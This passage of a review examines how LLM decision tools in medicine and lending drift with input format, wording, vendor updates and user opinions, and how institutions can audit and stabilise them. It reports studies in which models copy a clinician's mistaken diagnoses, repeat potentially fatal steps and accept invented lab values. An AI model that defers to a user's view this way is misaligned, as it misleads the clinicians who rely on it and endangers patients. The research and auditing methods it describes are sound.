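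Explanations have a similarly mixed record. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 patients each from a short description and at least one scan. They randomly assigned each radiologist to work alone or to see GPT-4 output in the form of a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. The other two kinds of output had no clear effect.

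Radiologists agreed with 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw its step-by-step reasoning, and with 25.0% to 30.6% when they saw little or no explanation. These figures don't support Spitzer and colleagues' conclusion that explanations help doctors find a model's mistakes. Much of the benefit of showing the reasoning may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right on 80% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and 75% without it. Among cases in which GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong across all three kinds of output, the reasoning no longer had a significant advantage. However, limiting the comparison to those cases also removed the ones where the kind of output mattered most.

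Radiologists were worse at catching GPT-4's errors when it gave a ranked list, even though doctors use such lists to keep other possibilities in mind. When the first suggestion on the list was wrong, radiologists matched it in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. Some of the difference between formats may come from the cases, because GPT-4 made its mistakes on different cases in each format.

The experiment also contains drift that no participant could have seen. On the same 20 cases, GPT-4's leading diagnosis was right in 13 when it produced a list and in 16 when it reasoned step by step, so the leading diagnosis must have changed in at least three cases. Each radiologist saw only one kind of output, as a doctor would in practice.

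### When the model repeats the doctor's opinion

A doctor may treat agreement with a model as confirmation, but models tend to adopt opinions that doctors have already given them. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested this in simulated conversations about 61 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The study ran eight models with different amounts of reasoning, making 21 variants. Each variant first proposed diagnoses and next steps on its own. It then received the same case with a clinician's diagnoses and plans, and an instruction to do its own analysis.

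After reading an expert's opinion, the models shared at least three diagnoses with the expert in 93.5% of conversations, up from 65.8%. They shared at least three next steps in 53.8% of conversations, up from 20.3%. The models' lists also included the correct diagnosis more often, by 20.4 percentage points on average. Some of that gain probably came from copying, since the expert's list already included the correct diagnosis.

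Lopez and colleagues also wrote opinions attributed to a clinician who had missed the correct diagnosis. These opinions lowered the rate at which models named the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o. Gemini 3 Pro's rate hardly changed. GPT-5's rate fell by 10.4 points without reasoning but by only 1.7 to 4.4 points at its higher reasoning settings.

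The misguided opinions included next steps that clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of these steps, GPT-5 with high reasoning 25.9%, and Gemini 3 Pro with high reasoning 11.1%. The newer models with more reasoning were considerably safer here, but they still repeated too many of these steps for a doctor to treat their agreement as independent.

A model's agreement is weaker evidence that a doctor is right if the model tends to copy the doctor. Suppose a doctor and a model are each right on 80% of yes-or-no decisions, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will both be right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so when they agree, they are right in 64 of 68 cases, or about 94%. If the model copies the doctor, they always agree but are right only 80% of the time. The doctor learns nothing from the agreement but may still become more confident.

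Models can also drift by copying the user's view, which reviewers are badly placed to notice. Two doctors with the same patient but different first guesses could each receive a recommendation that supports their own guess. A colleague's opinion is legitimate evidence, so a model should sometimes change its answer in response, but whether it does should depend on the quality of the argument. Sivanathan and colleagues cite tests with invented laboratory values, signs or diagnoses in which models accepted the false detail and built on it in 50% to 82% of cases. A reviewer who adds a mistaken detail to a prompt may therefore get a well-written answer that repeats the mistake.

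### When does review work?

Review works best when the reviewer has independent access to the facts. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A reviewer can often compare such a note with a recording or their own memory of the visit, and a garbled drug name is easy to spot. Omissions are harder to spot because the reviewer has to notice what is missing. They are a problem in decision support too. In the Kenyan clinics that Sivanathan and colleagues describe, 31.6% of the harmful recommendations left out a critical possible diagnosis.

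It also helps if the tool is rarely wrong. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomized trial in which the AI's prediction was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy fell in only 32 readings after pathologists used the AI, and 12 of those met the strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. This was an image model, and the pathologists could examine the tissue themselves. Someone reading a language model's summary of a long record may have no comparable way to check it without opening the record.

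Warnings about specific cases are another promising approach. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomized trial in which 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating with a red, yellow or green signal, based on the average judgement of three other models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial doesn't show which part of the warning helped. Planted errors may also be easier for other models to detect than problems with a plausible answer to a borderline case.

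Most of these trials measure whether a tool helps doctors. For review to work as a safeguard, doctors must also improve on the tool, and the evidence for that is weaker. Physicians were much more accurate with CORA's help than alone, but no more accurate than CORA itself. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI advice improved doctors' diagnoses whether it came before or after they formed their own opinion. As with CORA, doctors working with the AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. Recording one's own answer first is sensible but not enough. Chanda's physicians did this and still abandoned 17 of 48 correct answers when CORA was wrong.

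All of these trials tested health professionals, so their error rates can't be applied directly to loan officers or underwriters. Underwriters have one advantage, since they can check the figures in a credit memo directly against payslips and bank statements. But they get much poorer feedback. A doctor may see within days that a patient is getting worse, but a refused applicant never gets the chance to repay, so an underwriter could accept the model's mistaken refusals for years without seeing any sign of a mistake.

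## How can drift be detected before and during use?

Institutions can detect drift by giving a tool equivalent versions of the same cases and checking whether its answers differ more between versions than when it receives one version twice. The test is easy to run, but making sure the versions are equivalent is harder, and if they aren't, a correct answer can look like a fault. One test before deployment isn't enough, because vendors change and withdraw models on their own schedule.

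### A test before deployment

A hospital or lender could test a tool as follows.

1. Choose past cases at random from the institution's own records, then add a separate group of borderline ones, such as applicants close to a cut-off or patients whose urgency two nurses rated differently. Report the two groups separately. If 10% of all cases are borderline, and the tool changes its decision on 20% of those and 1% of the rest, the overall flip rate is 2.9%. A test in which half the cases were borderline would give 10.5%.
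2. Make versions that could occur in practice, and change one feature at a time. The order of the permitted answers counts as a feature too. In the complaint study, Priest offered one system the three remedies in all six possible orders.
3. Have people, or models from a different developer, check that the versions are equivalent. They should do this before seeing the tool's answers, because a checker who knows that a decision flipped may go looking for a reason.
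4. Submit every version at least twice, on different days if possible.
5. Add positive controls (changes that should alter the decision), as Priest did with complaints in which the bank was clearly at fault.
6. Compare the decisions and the cited facts case by case, since totals can hide changes that cancel out.
7. Report the results for each subgroup of patients or applicants, and by how serious each change is.

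The last step matters because a flip rate counts every change equally. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated two kinds of error in triage advice. Harm mainly means missing care that a patient needs, and overburden means recommending care that the patient doesn't need. Most of the five models they tested overburdened patients more than physicians did, and altered wording often made this worse. In the 2025 study of typos and dramatic language, also led by Gourabathina, altered wording moved advice towards staying at home. The two studies used different models and methods, so both results may be right, but an auditor can't assume which way a tool will drift.

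### Are the versions really equivalent?

A small change of wording can alter what follows from a text. *LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that is told "My car has four wheels" and asked whether "I own a car" follows. It answers "yes". When "vehicle" replaces "car" in the first sentence, it answers "unknown", which is correct because a four-wheeled vehicle might be a quad bike. A test that treated the two words as synonyms would wrongly count the changed answer as an error. The same thing could happen with a medical record if a rewrite turned "allergic to penicillin" into "allergic to an antibiotic".

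Whether two inputs are equivalent also depends on the decision. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of 93 studies of metamorphic testing, illustrates the method by changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". Both sentences are positive, so a program that only labels reviews as positive, neutral or negative should treat them alike, but one that awards stars should not. "Good" and "excellent" recovery may mean the same to someone deciding whether to send an ambulance, but not to someone deciding when a patient can go home.

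Zheng and colleagues point out that a rule demanding too little consistency misses real faults, while one demanding too much raises false alarms. Language models can now propose such rules automatically, but some of them sound plausible and are wrong, so testers spend their effort checking rules rather than writing them.

Zhou and colleagues reword facts using formal logic, which reduces the risk of changing their meaning. Their software applies a logical law that guarantees the same meaning, and a language model then translates the result back into English, so only the translation can introduce an error. For example, "All social media applications have chat features or video features" becomes a statement that any given application either isn't for social media or has chat or video features. On 3,091 such pairs, six models changed their answers between 20.8% (Claude 4.5 Sonnet) and 29.4%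 (DeepSeek Reasoner) of the time.

Those rates would be a poor forecast for a hospital. The highest came from replacing names with abstract symbols (33.1% on average) and from rewriting the conclusion (33.8%), for instance by adding "or five times five equals one", which nobody does in patient records. Changes to the premises, such as reordering or repeating facts, are more realistic, and they altered 16.3% of answers. The researchers also tried to rule out chance by setting the temperature to zero, but that doesn't fully rule it out, and they couldn't set the temperature of the reasoning models.

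Gourabathina and colleagues used doctors' judgement instead of logic. About three physicians assessed each version of a case, and no physician saw two versions of the same case. The researchers then repeated their analysis on only the cases where the physicians' majority recommendation stayed the same after the rewrite. The models' accuracy still fell, by 1.3 percentage points for MedGemma-27B, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 14.2 for DeepSeek-R1-32B. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but this is weak evidence that they were steady, because the researchers had selected the cases on which physicians were steady.

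Gourabathina and colleagues acknowledge that two versions of a case aren't necessarily equivalent just because a doctor would give the same yes-or-no recommendation for both. A rewrite might make an illness sound slightly worse without changing the doctor's advice, and a more cautious tool could then legitimately change its own. An auditor therefore needs to check both that the facts are the same and that professionals would make the same decision. If only the file format changes, a program can do most of the first check by comparing the fields, but changes in wording need human reviewers. If reviewers disagree about a pair, the auditor can report the flip rate with and without it.

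### What automated tools do

*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2026) describes an open-source tool that automates much of the procedure. The user supplies the model, the texts, the task instructions and the changes to test. The tool alters each text, sends both versions to the model, compares the answers and records any that break the rule. Ordinary code makes simple changes such as extra spaces, while a language model writes the paraphrases.

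In one example, GPT-4o had to use a text to answer which geological features glaciers form. The text defined a cirque as the area where a glacier forms but didn't contain the answer, and GPT-4o correctly replied "unknown". When the tool added random spaces, GPT-4o replied "cirque".

Cho and colleagues ran the tool 561,267 times on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2, using 36 kinds of change, and found an average failure rate of 18%. They checked 937 reported failures by hand and found that between 0% and 70% were false alarms, depending on the change and the task. If a tool reports failures on 18% of pairs and 70% of those are false, the true rate is 5.4%. A raw failure rate is therefore of little use until someone has checked a sample of the failures for each kind of change.

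An auditor would also need to change some of the tool's default settings. By default, the model under test writes its own paraphrases, but Zheng and colleagues recommend using different model families for writing, answering and judging so that the models share fewer biases. The tool also compares some free-text answers with a similarity score, which might rate "approve" and "do not approve" as close. Comparing the decision field directly is safer for decision support.

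Consistency tests cannot detect answers that are consistently wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' main test, both answers were wrong but still followed the consistency rule in 13.9% to 22.2% of pairs. Evaluators therefore need to test accuracy as well as consistency.

### Which statistics does an auditor need?

Suppose a lender submits 300 applications both as plain text and as JSON. The tool approves 20 applicants only in plain text and 8 only in JSON, and makes the same decision on the other 272. McNemar's test shows whether such an imbalance is likely to be chance. It ignores the 272 and compares the two kinds of flip, *b* and *c*:

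χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c).

Here the result is 12²/28 = 5.1. If both kinds of flip were equally likely, a result above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time, so JSON probably lowers the approval rate. When there are few flips, auditors should use an exact version of the test, which treats each flip as a coin toss.

McNemar's test detects drift only when more decisions flip in one direction than in the other. When opposite flips cancel out, the test statistic is zero, as is the gap between group averages, so a tool can pass at any flip rate.

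To find out whether the format causes flips, the auditor has to subtract the repeat-run baseline. Write d(A, B) for the share of cases on which a run of version A disagrees with a run of version B, and d(A, A) and d(B, B) for the disagreement between two runs of the same version. Then

excess = d(A, B) − ½[d(A, A) + d(B, B)].

Both versions need repeated runs, because the model's answers may vary more with one than with the other. If the format has no effect, the average excess should be zero.

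When a model's answers vary between identical runs, a large effect can produce a small excess. If the model approves an applicant with probability *p* in version A and *q* in version B, the excess is (p − q)², which equals the flip rate if the model is perfectly repeatable. Suppose a change of format lowers an applicant's chance of approval from 90% to 70%. Two runs then disagree 34% of the time if they use different versions, and 30% of the time on average if they use the same one. The excess is only 4 percentage points, although the applicant's chance of approval fell by 20. If the model's answers vary, the auditor should therefore run each version many times and also report how far the chance of approval moved.

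### How many cases are enough?

A test that finds no flips doesn't prove that there are none. If the true flip rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no flips in *n* independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

A lender that found no flips in 300 pairs could still have a flip rate of about 1%. If it then processed 10,000 applications, the decision could depend on the format in around 100 of them.

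| Pairs tested without a flip | Highest plausible flip rate | Flips in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950 |
| 100 | 3.0% | 300 |
| 300 | 1.0% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

A single flip among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The limits for subgroups are much higher. If only 30 of the 300 patients in a test were over 80, finding no flips would still be compatible with a flip rate of up to 9.5% in that age group.

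The pairs also have to be independent. Thirty applications in ten formats each give 300 comparisons, but they contain much less information than 300 different applications. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) sent 5,400 requests about startup investments to GPT-4.1 on each of two dates a year apart, but the invented founders had only 36 names between them. The change in the model's preference for founders from elite universities was statistically significant when Facchini treated every request as independent (p = 0.029), but not when the requests were grouped by name (p = 0.585).

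### Do decisions change after an update?

Facchini's study also provides some of the best evidence on how a model behaves over time. GPT-4.1 received the same set of requests in September 2025 and September 2026 under the same dated identifier, which should always refer to one version of a model. For each request, the model decided whether to invest in a startup and how much. The pitch stayed the same, while the founder's name and university varied.

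The model invested every time on both dates, so a log of yes-or-no decisions would have shown no change, but the amounts it invested changed. Founders from elite universities received an average of €16,950 more than others in 2025 and €12,966 more in 2026, and an advantage for founders with French names disappeared. Nine such effects differed significantly between the two years when tested together (p = 0.005), but none did individually after Facchini grouped the requests by name and corrected for multiple tests.

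Facchini repeated the test five weeks later to see how much the model varied over a shorter time. The effect of an elite university had changed about ten times as much over the year as over those five weeks. For three of the nine effects, including gender, the change over the year was less than twice the five-week change, so it may be ordinary variation.

Within the same five weeks, the extra amount Claude Fable 5.1 gave founders from elite universities roughly doubled, from €36,709 to about €71,000, with the same identifier and settings. The test was repeated only once, so it doesn't show how often such jumps occur.

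When a vendor replaced a model, the yes-or-no decisions changed too. DeepSeek-V3.1 invested in 58.9% of cases in 2025 and its successor in 73.9% a year later, so at least 15% of the decisions must have differed. The gap in funding rates between founders from elite and other universities grew from 7 to 33 percentage points. Among funded founders, the gap in amounts shrank from €30,435 to €9,403, so a fund that monitored only the amounts would have thought the preference for elite universities was weakening.

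A model's behaviour can change under the same dated identifier, because vendors can change the software around the model without changing its weights. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports such a change in a Claude model whose vendor promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an identifier. At a low-effort setting, the model used extra reasoning in 59% of runs in June and in none later. One measure of its bias halved while a related one stayed exactly the same, so an overall score could have hidden the change.

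Some apparent updates may be chance. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed one the next, and suggests a silent change in the vendor's infrastructure as the cause. Without repeated attempts on each day, random variation is at least as likely an explanation. Facchini cites evidence of stability from a study in which early and late versions of GPT-3.5 showed largely the same biases in 18 kinds of managerial decision.

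None of these studies compares clinical decisions before and after an update. Investment is closer to lending than to medicine, but answers to an open-ended question about how much to invest in a startup can probably drift more than decisions on a loan application with fixed rules.

### Reference cases and replay

An institution can measure the effect of an update by keeping a fixed set of reference cases and rerunning them whenever the model or another part of the product changes. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that new prompt templates, search software or documents can also alter a product's behaviour without any visible change to its code.

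*RADE* (2026) proposes a simple measure, the probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request:

D = P(g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)).

It recommends rerunning the fixed set together with a fresh one, since the fixed cases may no longer resemble current ones. Someone has to examine the cases whose outcomes changed, because the update may have corrected an error. The measure also misses changes in an answer's content that leave the outcome the same, which include most evidence drift. It counts chance variation as change unless the institution subtracts a baseline, and the institution can collect the old model's baseline only while that model is available. A year after Facchini's first test, only one of the four original models was still available under the same identifier and through the same service. Vendors' notice periods ranged from none to six months.

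The reference cases need their own version numbers, because a hospital that updated its answer key and its model in the same week could easily mistake the effect of one change for that of the other. *AusClinBench* (2026), which tests models against Australian clinical policy, corrected its answer on acute rheumatic fever in October 2026 to match the current guideline. Because it had stored the models' replies, it could rescore them without running the models again. Earlier releases had changed the scoring of other questions, so some scores from different releases aren't comparable.

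Investigating a single disputed decision requires a detailed log. Zheng and colleagues recommend recording the model version, settings, prompt template, document collection and state of any connected tools. For file uploads, the log should also contain the text the model received, if the vendor makes it available, because the original file doesn't show what a parser lost.

The log from Facchini's first test was incomplete because it didn't record which model the vendors reported using. Billing records later supported the identity of three models, but OpenAI's records no longer went back far enough to confirm GPT-4.1. Facchini had kept every prompt and could show that the wording was identical in both years. Once a vendor withdraws a model, nobody can rerun its decisions, so the stored answers may be the only evidence.

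### Checking live cases

An institution can also submit a second version of a random sample of live cases and have a person decide any case where the two answers conflict. A lender with 2,000 applications a month that resubmitted 5% of them would test 100 a month. If the answers would conflict for 1% of all applications, the lender would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one conflict in the first month and a 95% chance within three months.

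It takes less work to track how often the tool makes each decision and cites each kind of fact. A sudden rise in refusals, or in answers that mention age, is worth investigating. These rates don't reveal decisions that flip in opposite directions and cancel out, and they can change because the applicants change. Calculating the rates separately for each file format helps with both problems. If refusals rise only among applications that arrive as JSON, a change in the economy is an unlikely cause.

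The monitoring software can fail silently too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) analyses 22 incidents in a personal-assistant system run by Wu. The system had 4,286 automated tests, but a person reading its output discovered about 70% of the silent failures. Sixty-seven of its checks had been running on empty text for months. Wu now breaks the system on purpose to see whether each check raises an alarm. A lender could test its monitoring software in the same way by adding a pair of answers that it knows to conflict.

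In a review of 15 of these incidents, Wu found that the system's rule-based checks had prevented none of them but could block 87% from happening again. Reference cases probably have the same weakness, since people choose them with known problems in mind. However, Wu's results come from one system and one operator, and some of the system's failures were invented news stories, which a reader could notice much more easily than drift.

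### Monitoring abilities instead of tasks

A hospital may use one model for dozens of tasks, and few hospitals could monitor each one closely. Kellogg and colleagues argue that hospitals should instead monitor the abilities that several tasks share, such as summarising or classifying. In their hypothetical example, a model writes hospital summaries, visit notes and discharge instructions, and each task has only a few reports of missing information. The hospital pools the reports and finds that the omissions occur when the input exceeds a certain length, so one fix improves all three tasks.

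Combining reports across tasks makes an increase easier to distinguish from chance. Suppose each of three tasks normally has two reports a month and now has four, raising the total from six to 12. Chance alone would produce four or more reports in any one task about 14% of the time, but 12 or more across all three only about 2% of the time.

Pooling can also make a fault that affects only one task harder to notice. If only the triage tool reads spreadsheets, its errors could go unnoticed among thousands of sound summaries. Kellogg and colleagues accept that very high-risk uses will probably still need their own monitoring and human oversight. They also say that hospitals have yet to work out a full list of abilities, how often to test them and how many errors should trigger an alarm. Their proposal would be most useful for detecting drift if hospitals that use the same model compared results,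 which they could do without sharing patients' data.

### Can one model check another?

No hospital has enough staff to read everything its models write, so Kellogg and colleagues suggest that a second model screen the output and people review what it flags. Reviewers then never see the mistakes that the second model misses. Zhou and colleagues' own audit had this weakness. GPT-5.4 screened 360 reported faults and flagged 54 as doubtful, and people checked only those. The audit found five false reports, a rate of 1.4%, but that rate is correct only if GPT-5.4 was right about the other 306. If 15 of those were also false, the rate would be 5.6%. Reviewers should therefore also check a random sample of the cases that the second model does not flag.

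Two judges may also disagree. In the complaint study, one auditing model found changed facts in more than three times as many rewrites as the other. A judge that sees one answer at a time is no better at detecting drift than a doctor in the same position. A simple program can compare two decisions more reliably than a judge can. The judge can then compare the free-text reasons, which the program can't do well.

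Models used as judges can also change. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) measured the influence of a GPT-4o evaluator on the preferences of AI agents. The effect averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May 2026 and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June, under the same dated model identifier. The paper concludes that OpenAI must have silently updated the model. A fault in the test software could also produce a result of exactly zero, but either cause would have ruined a monitoring system that depended on this judge. Kellogg and colleagues say that a judge needs validation for each thing it checks, and continuing oversight after that. A hospital could have the judge rescore a fixed set of human-scored answers each month. Without such a set, it couldn't tell whether a sudden improvement came from the tool or from the judge.

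## What makes decisions more stable, and at what cost?

The most effective remedies change the input before the model sees it. In one test, converting every file to a single format removed nearly all disagreement between formats, while a majority vote over repeated runs removed little. Instructions to the model helped less, and rewriting complaints in a standard style did not make individual decisions noticeably more stable. A stable decision can be wrong, so institutions need to check how a remedy affects accuracy as well as agreement.

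### One format for every file

Canonicalization means converting every input to one standard format or wording before it reaches the model. Zhang and colleagues call their version for files format routing. They used earlier results to find the format in which each workflow did best on each task, then converted every file to that format. OpenAI's workflow, for example, received MedQA questions as Markdown even if they started as CSV files. For comparison, they also tried voting, in which they ran each file three times in its original format and took the majority decision. They tested both methods on the MedQA and Construct sets but not on the credit-card records.

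| Rule | Cases that broke it before | Reduction with voting (points) | Reduction with routing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same decision in every format | 44.30% | 7.08 | 44.21 |
| Similar evidence in every format | 18.23% | 0.00 | 18.23 |
| Equally repeatable in every format | 53.37% | 53.37 | 48.83 |

Routing is almost guaranteed to remove disagreement between formats, because if a program turns all four files into the same Markdown file, the four answers can differ only by chance. The 44.21-point reduction probably excludes even these chance differences, because Alibaba's workflow still broke the stability rule on 24.6% of MedQA questions after routing, which suggests that repeated runs of the same file still disagreed. Voting is also guaranteed a perfect result on the stability rule, because it turns three runs into one answer and leaves no repeats to compare.

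The effect on accuracy is more informative than agreement across formats, because a lender could get the same agreement by converting every file to the worst format. If Alibaba's workflow received every Construct case as a CSV file, its decisions would no longer vary by format, but accuracy would be 56 points lower than with plain text. Routing to the best format raised the accuracy of OpenAI's workflow on Construct from 69.93% with CSV to 98.67% with Markdown. But Markdown was no more accurate than plain text in that test, so decisions would not become more accurate at an institution whose records already arrive as plain text.

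Voting reduces chance variation, but it can't correct a format that pushes the answer in one direction. Suppose a workflow answers "high risk" 90% of the time when a client's file is in Markdown and 10% of the time when it is in JSON. One run of each will disagree 82% of the time. An answer with probability *q* wins a majority of three runs with probability

3q² − 2q³,

which is 2.8% when *q* is 10%. Each format therefore becomes more consistent on its own, but the two majority decisions now disagree about 95% of the time. Something similar may have happened with Alibaba's workflow on MedQA, where voting raised the share of conflicting decisions by 4.27 points.

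Converting a file takes little effort, but an institution has to find the best format for each workflow and task, and that format may change after an update. Zhang and colleagues suggest rechecking it with a small set of test cases. This is harder in lending, where the lender needs past loans with known outcomes to tell which format predicts default best. The choice can also make the lender stricter. If one format leads a workflow to call more clients high risk, converting every file to that format would make the lender refuse more people, while its decisions would still look consistent.

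### Both halves of the odds

A similar conversion worked for odds that people describe as a gain or a loss. Zhang, Cui and colleagues found that the two wordings produced different answers in 34.20% of comparisons. When every version stated both the chance of success and the chance of failure, the rate fell to 6.68%, about the same as for repeated runs of one version (7.12%). Instructing the models to work out both probabilities and base their recommendation on them lowered the rate only to 22.83%.

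The instruction also only partly reduced the effect of the loss wording on the models' risk ratings, from an increase of 0.363 points on a five-point scale to 0.154. Including both probabilities in the text nearly eliminated the difference. Conversion removes the difference in wording before the model reads the text, while an instruction relies on the model to correct for it. In the GPT-4 Turbo mortgage test, telling the model to use no bias also closed only part of the racial gap in interest rates.

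This remedy requires a stated probability and exactly two outcomes, so it can't help when a doctor writes that "most patients do well". The test was also small, and Zhang, Cui and colleagues caution that steadier advice isn't necessarily better.

### One style for every complaint

Priest tested whether a standard writing style would make decisions about bank complaints fairer and steadier. GPT-4o-mini took 500 complaints, each written in 36 social styles, and rewrote them as plain, polite, chronological accounts before the systems chose a remedy. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social-status gap by 87%.

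Those percentages refer to the average remedy on a scale from 0 to 2. The gaps in money awards shrank less, by about 78% for education (from 0.63 to 0.14 percentage points) and 48% for status (from 0.80 to 0.42). Priest repeated the decisions for 100 complaints on a single day, but the new estimates were too imprecise to confirm the reductions.

Before the rewriting, Jev, which returns a probability for each remedy, slightly favoured older and college-educated styles. Afterwards, it favoured younger and high-school styles by nearly as much. A bank would therefore have to test a rewriting tool together with the system that makes its decisions.

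Individual decisions did not become detectably steadier with either system, probably because the rewriting did not produce a standard text. Only 799 of the 55,800 rewrites were word-for-word copies of another. GPT-4o-mini turned 36 versions of a complaint into mostly new paraphrases, so the decision could still depend on the phrasing. Priest also rewrote each complaint in three standard styles and took a majority vote. This tripled the cost and lowered GPT-4o-mini's disagreement about money from 4.1% to 3.6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

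Standardizing a complaint with a single rewrite takes one extra request of about the same size as the decision itself, but it can change the complaint in ways that matter. In 6.5% of the rewrites, at least one of two auditing models flagged a change that could affect the remedy. The rewrites were also less emotional, and distress can be a sign that a customer is vulnerable. Priest recommends using the rewrite only for the automated decision and keeping the original for the record and for human reviewers.

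The loss could be more dangerous in medicine. All five models that Li, Sanchez and colleagues tested named fewer dangerous conditions when given neutral summaries of patients' requests.

### Training for consistency

Developers can also train a model to give the same answer to different wordings of a question. *Flip-Flop Consistency* (Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to do this without being given the correct answers. The model first answers several wordings of the same question. If more than half of its answers agree, the training treats the majority answer as correct for every wording. Otherwise, it skips the question.

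Suppose a model refuses a loan in seven of ten wordings and approves it in three. The majority answer *c* is a refusal, and the training reduces

L = −(1/V) × Σ log P(c | version v),

where *V* is the number of versions and the sum runs over all of them. *L* falls as the model assigns a higher probability to refusal in each wording, including the three that led to approval. A second part of the method moves the probabilities for dissenting or hesitant versions closer to those for the versions that gave the majority answer most confidently.

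On 11 sets of general language tasks, the training raised agreement by an average of 11.62% and F1 scores by an average of 8.94%, with F1 improving on nine of the sets. Training on the majority answer alone still raised F1 by 8.36%. When Hejabi and colleagues trained a model on one set and tested it on another, agreement rose in 64 of 80 combinations, so the benefit didn't always carry over to other tasks.

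The method assumes that the majority is usually right. The higher F1 scores suggest that it was for most of these tasks. But if the applicant in the example deserved the loan, the training would have removed the three correct answers. A later consistency test would not reveal the mistake, because all ten wordings would produce the same refusal.

Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025), in *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization*, worked on tasks closer to finance. They report that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for preferred outputs, made a small Llama 3 model's investment and job advice vary less between equivalent prompts. However, they define consistency by how much information the answers contain. Two equally informative answers can recommend different investments, so a lender would also need to compare the recommendations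 themselves.

Prabhune and colleagues point out that some variation is desirable, since medical advice should depend on a patient's age, pregnancy and other illnesses. A hospital that trained a model to ignore wording would therefore need positive controls to check that the model still responded to such facts. The hospital would also need access to the model's weights or a vendor willing to do the training.

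### Let the model read and a rule decide

In another design, the language model only extracts facts from the record, and a fixed rule or a validated scorecard turns those facts into a decision. The same extracted facts always lead to the same decision, so any drift must come from the extraction.

*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) tested this design on 1,200 synthetic emergency cases and six clinical scores. One score, HEART, places patients with chest pain at low risk (0–3 points), moderate risk (4–6) or high risk (7 or more). Claude Haiku 4.5 read each note and marked every input as present, absent or unknown, with a quotation as evidence. If the quotation didn't appear in the note, a program changed the input to unknown. The program then calculated the lowest and highest scores still possible.

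Suppose the inputs in the note total 2 points, but the note doesn't mention troponin, a blood marker of heart damage that can add up to 2 more. The final score could be anywhere from 2 to 4, which covers both low and moderate risk, so the program prompts the clinician for the troponin result. If the other inputs totaled 0, the program wouldn't prompt for it, because the patient would be at low risk whatever the result.

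The design chose the correct risk category in 99.4% of cases. When Vera Zúñiga had the program treat missing inputs as normal, accuracy fell to 91.2%, and 8.5% of patients received too low a risk category. An "unknown" option could also help with the file-reading problem. If a parser lost the column of troponin results, the program would request them instead of treating them as normal. The study did not test this because it used written notes.

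The rules did not make the system more accurate than a strong model working alone. Claude Opus 5.5, which read the notes, asked questions and chose the category itself, was right in 99.6% of cases. It did slightly better than the rule-based design on messy notes (99.8% against 98.6%), but worse when a simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none (83.5% against 87.0%). The rules' main advantage is that an auditor can see which facts produced a decision and repeat the calculation exactly.

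Extraction errors remain, and they add up when a decision depends on several values. *Dementia-R1* (2026) reports that a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model extracted values from clinical notes with 98.17% accuracy, based on a check of 600 values. At that rate, if errors are independent, a scorecard that needs ten values would contain at least one error for about 17% of patients. Many of those errors wouldn't change the decision, but near a cut-off even a small one could.

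Some of the errors in that check came from assigning a result to the wrong date. *From Scores to Steps* (2025) lists wrong values, units and times as one class of error in medical calculations. In another class, the model copies the number correctly but misjudges what it means, for example by choosing the wrong level of severity. A fixed rule can't prevent these misjudgments if the model has to judge severity during extraction. The HEART score, for instance, depends partly on how suspicious the patient's story sounds, so dramatic wording could still affect it.

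Vera Zúñiga also ran the extraction on 584 published case reports. These real notes were harder than the synthetic ones, and in 5–7% of them, extraction errors put the true score outside the range the program had calculated. Only 52% of the reports contained enough information to determine the risk category, and for HEART, only 13% did.

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (2026) adds a third step to the design. In its lung-cancer example, the model extracts facts such as the tumour's size and whether it has invaded nearby tissue. Fixed rules then work out the cancer's stage and select the treatment decision from a guideline, and the model writes an answer within that decision. Someone still has to check the answer against the decision, because a language model's text can contradict what it is supposed to explain, as phi-2's did when it reversed the effect of a loan's purpose.

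The design suits lending because many lenders already have a validated scorecard and would need the language model only to fill in its fields. But a scorecard ignores anything outside those fields, such as a letter explaining that a missed payment was the bank's error.

### Sending unstable cases to a person

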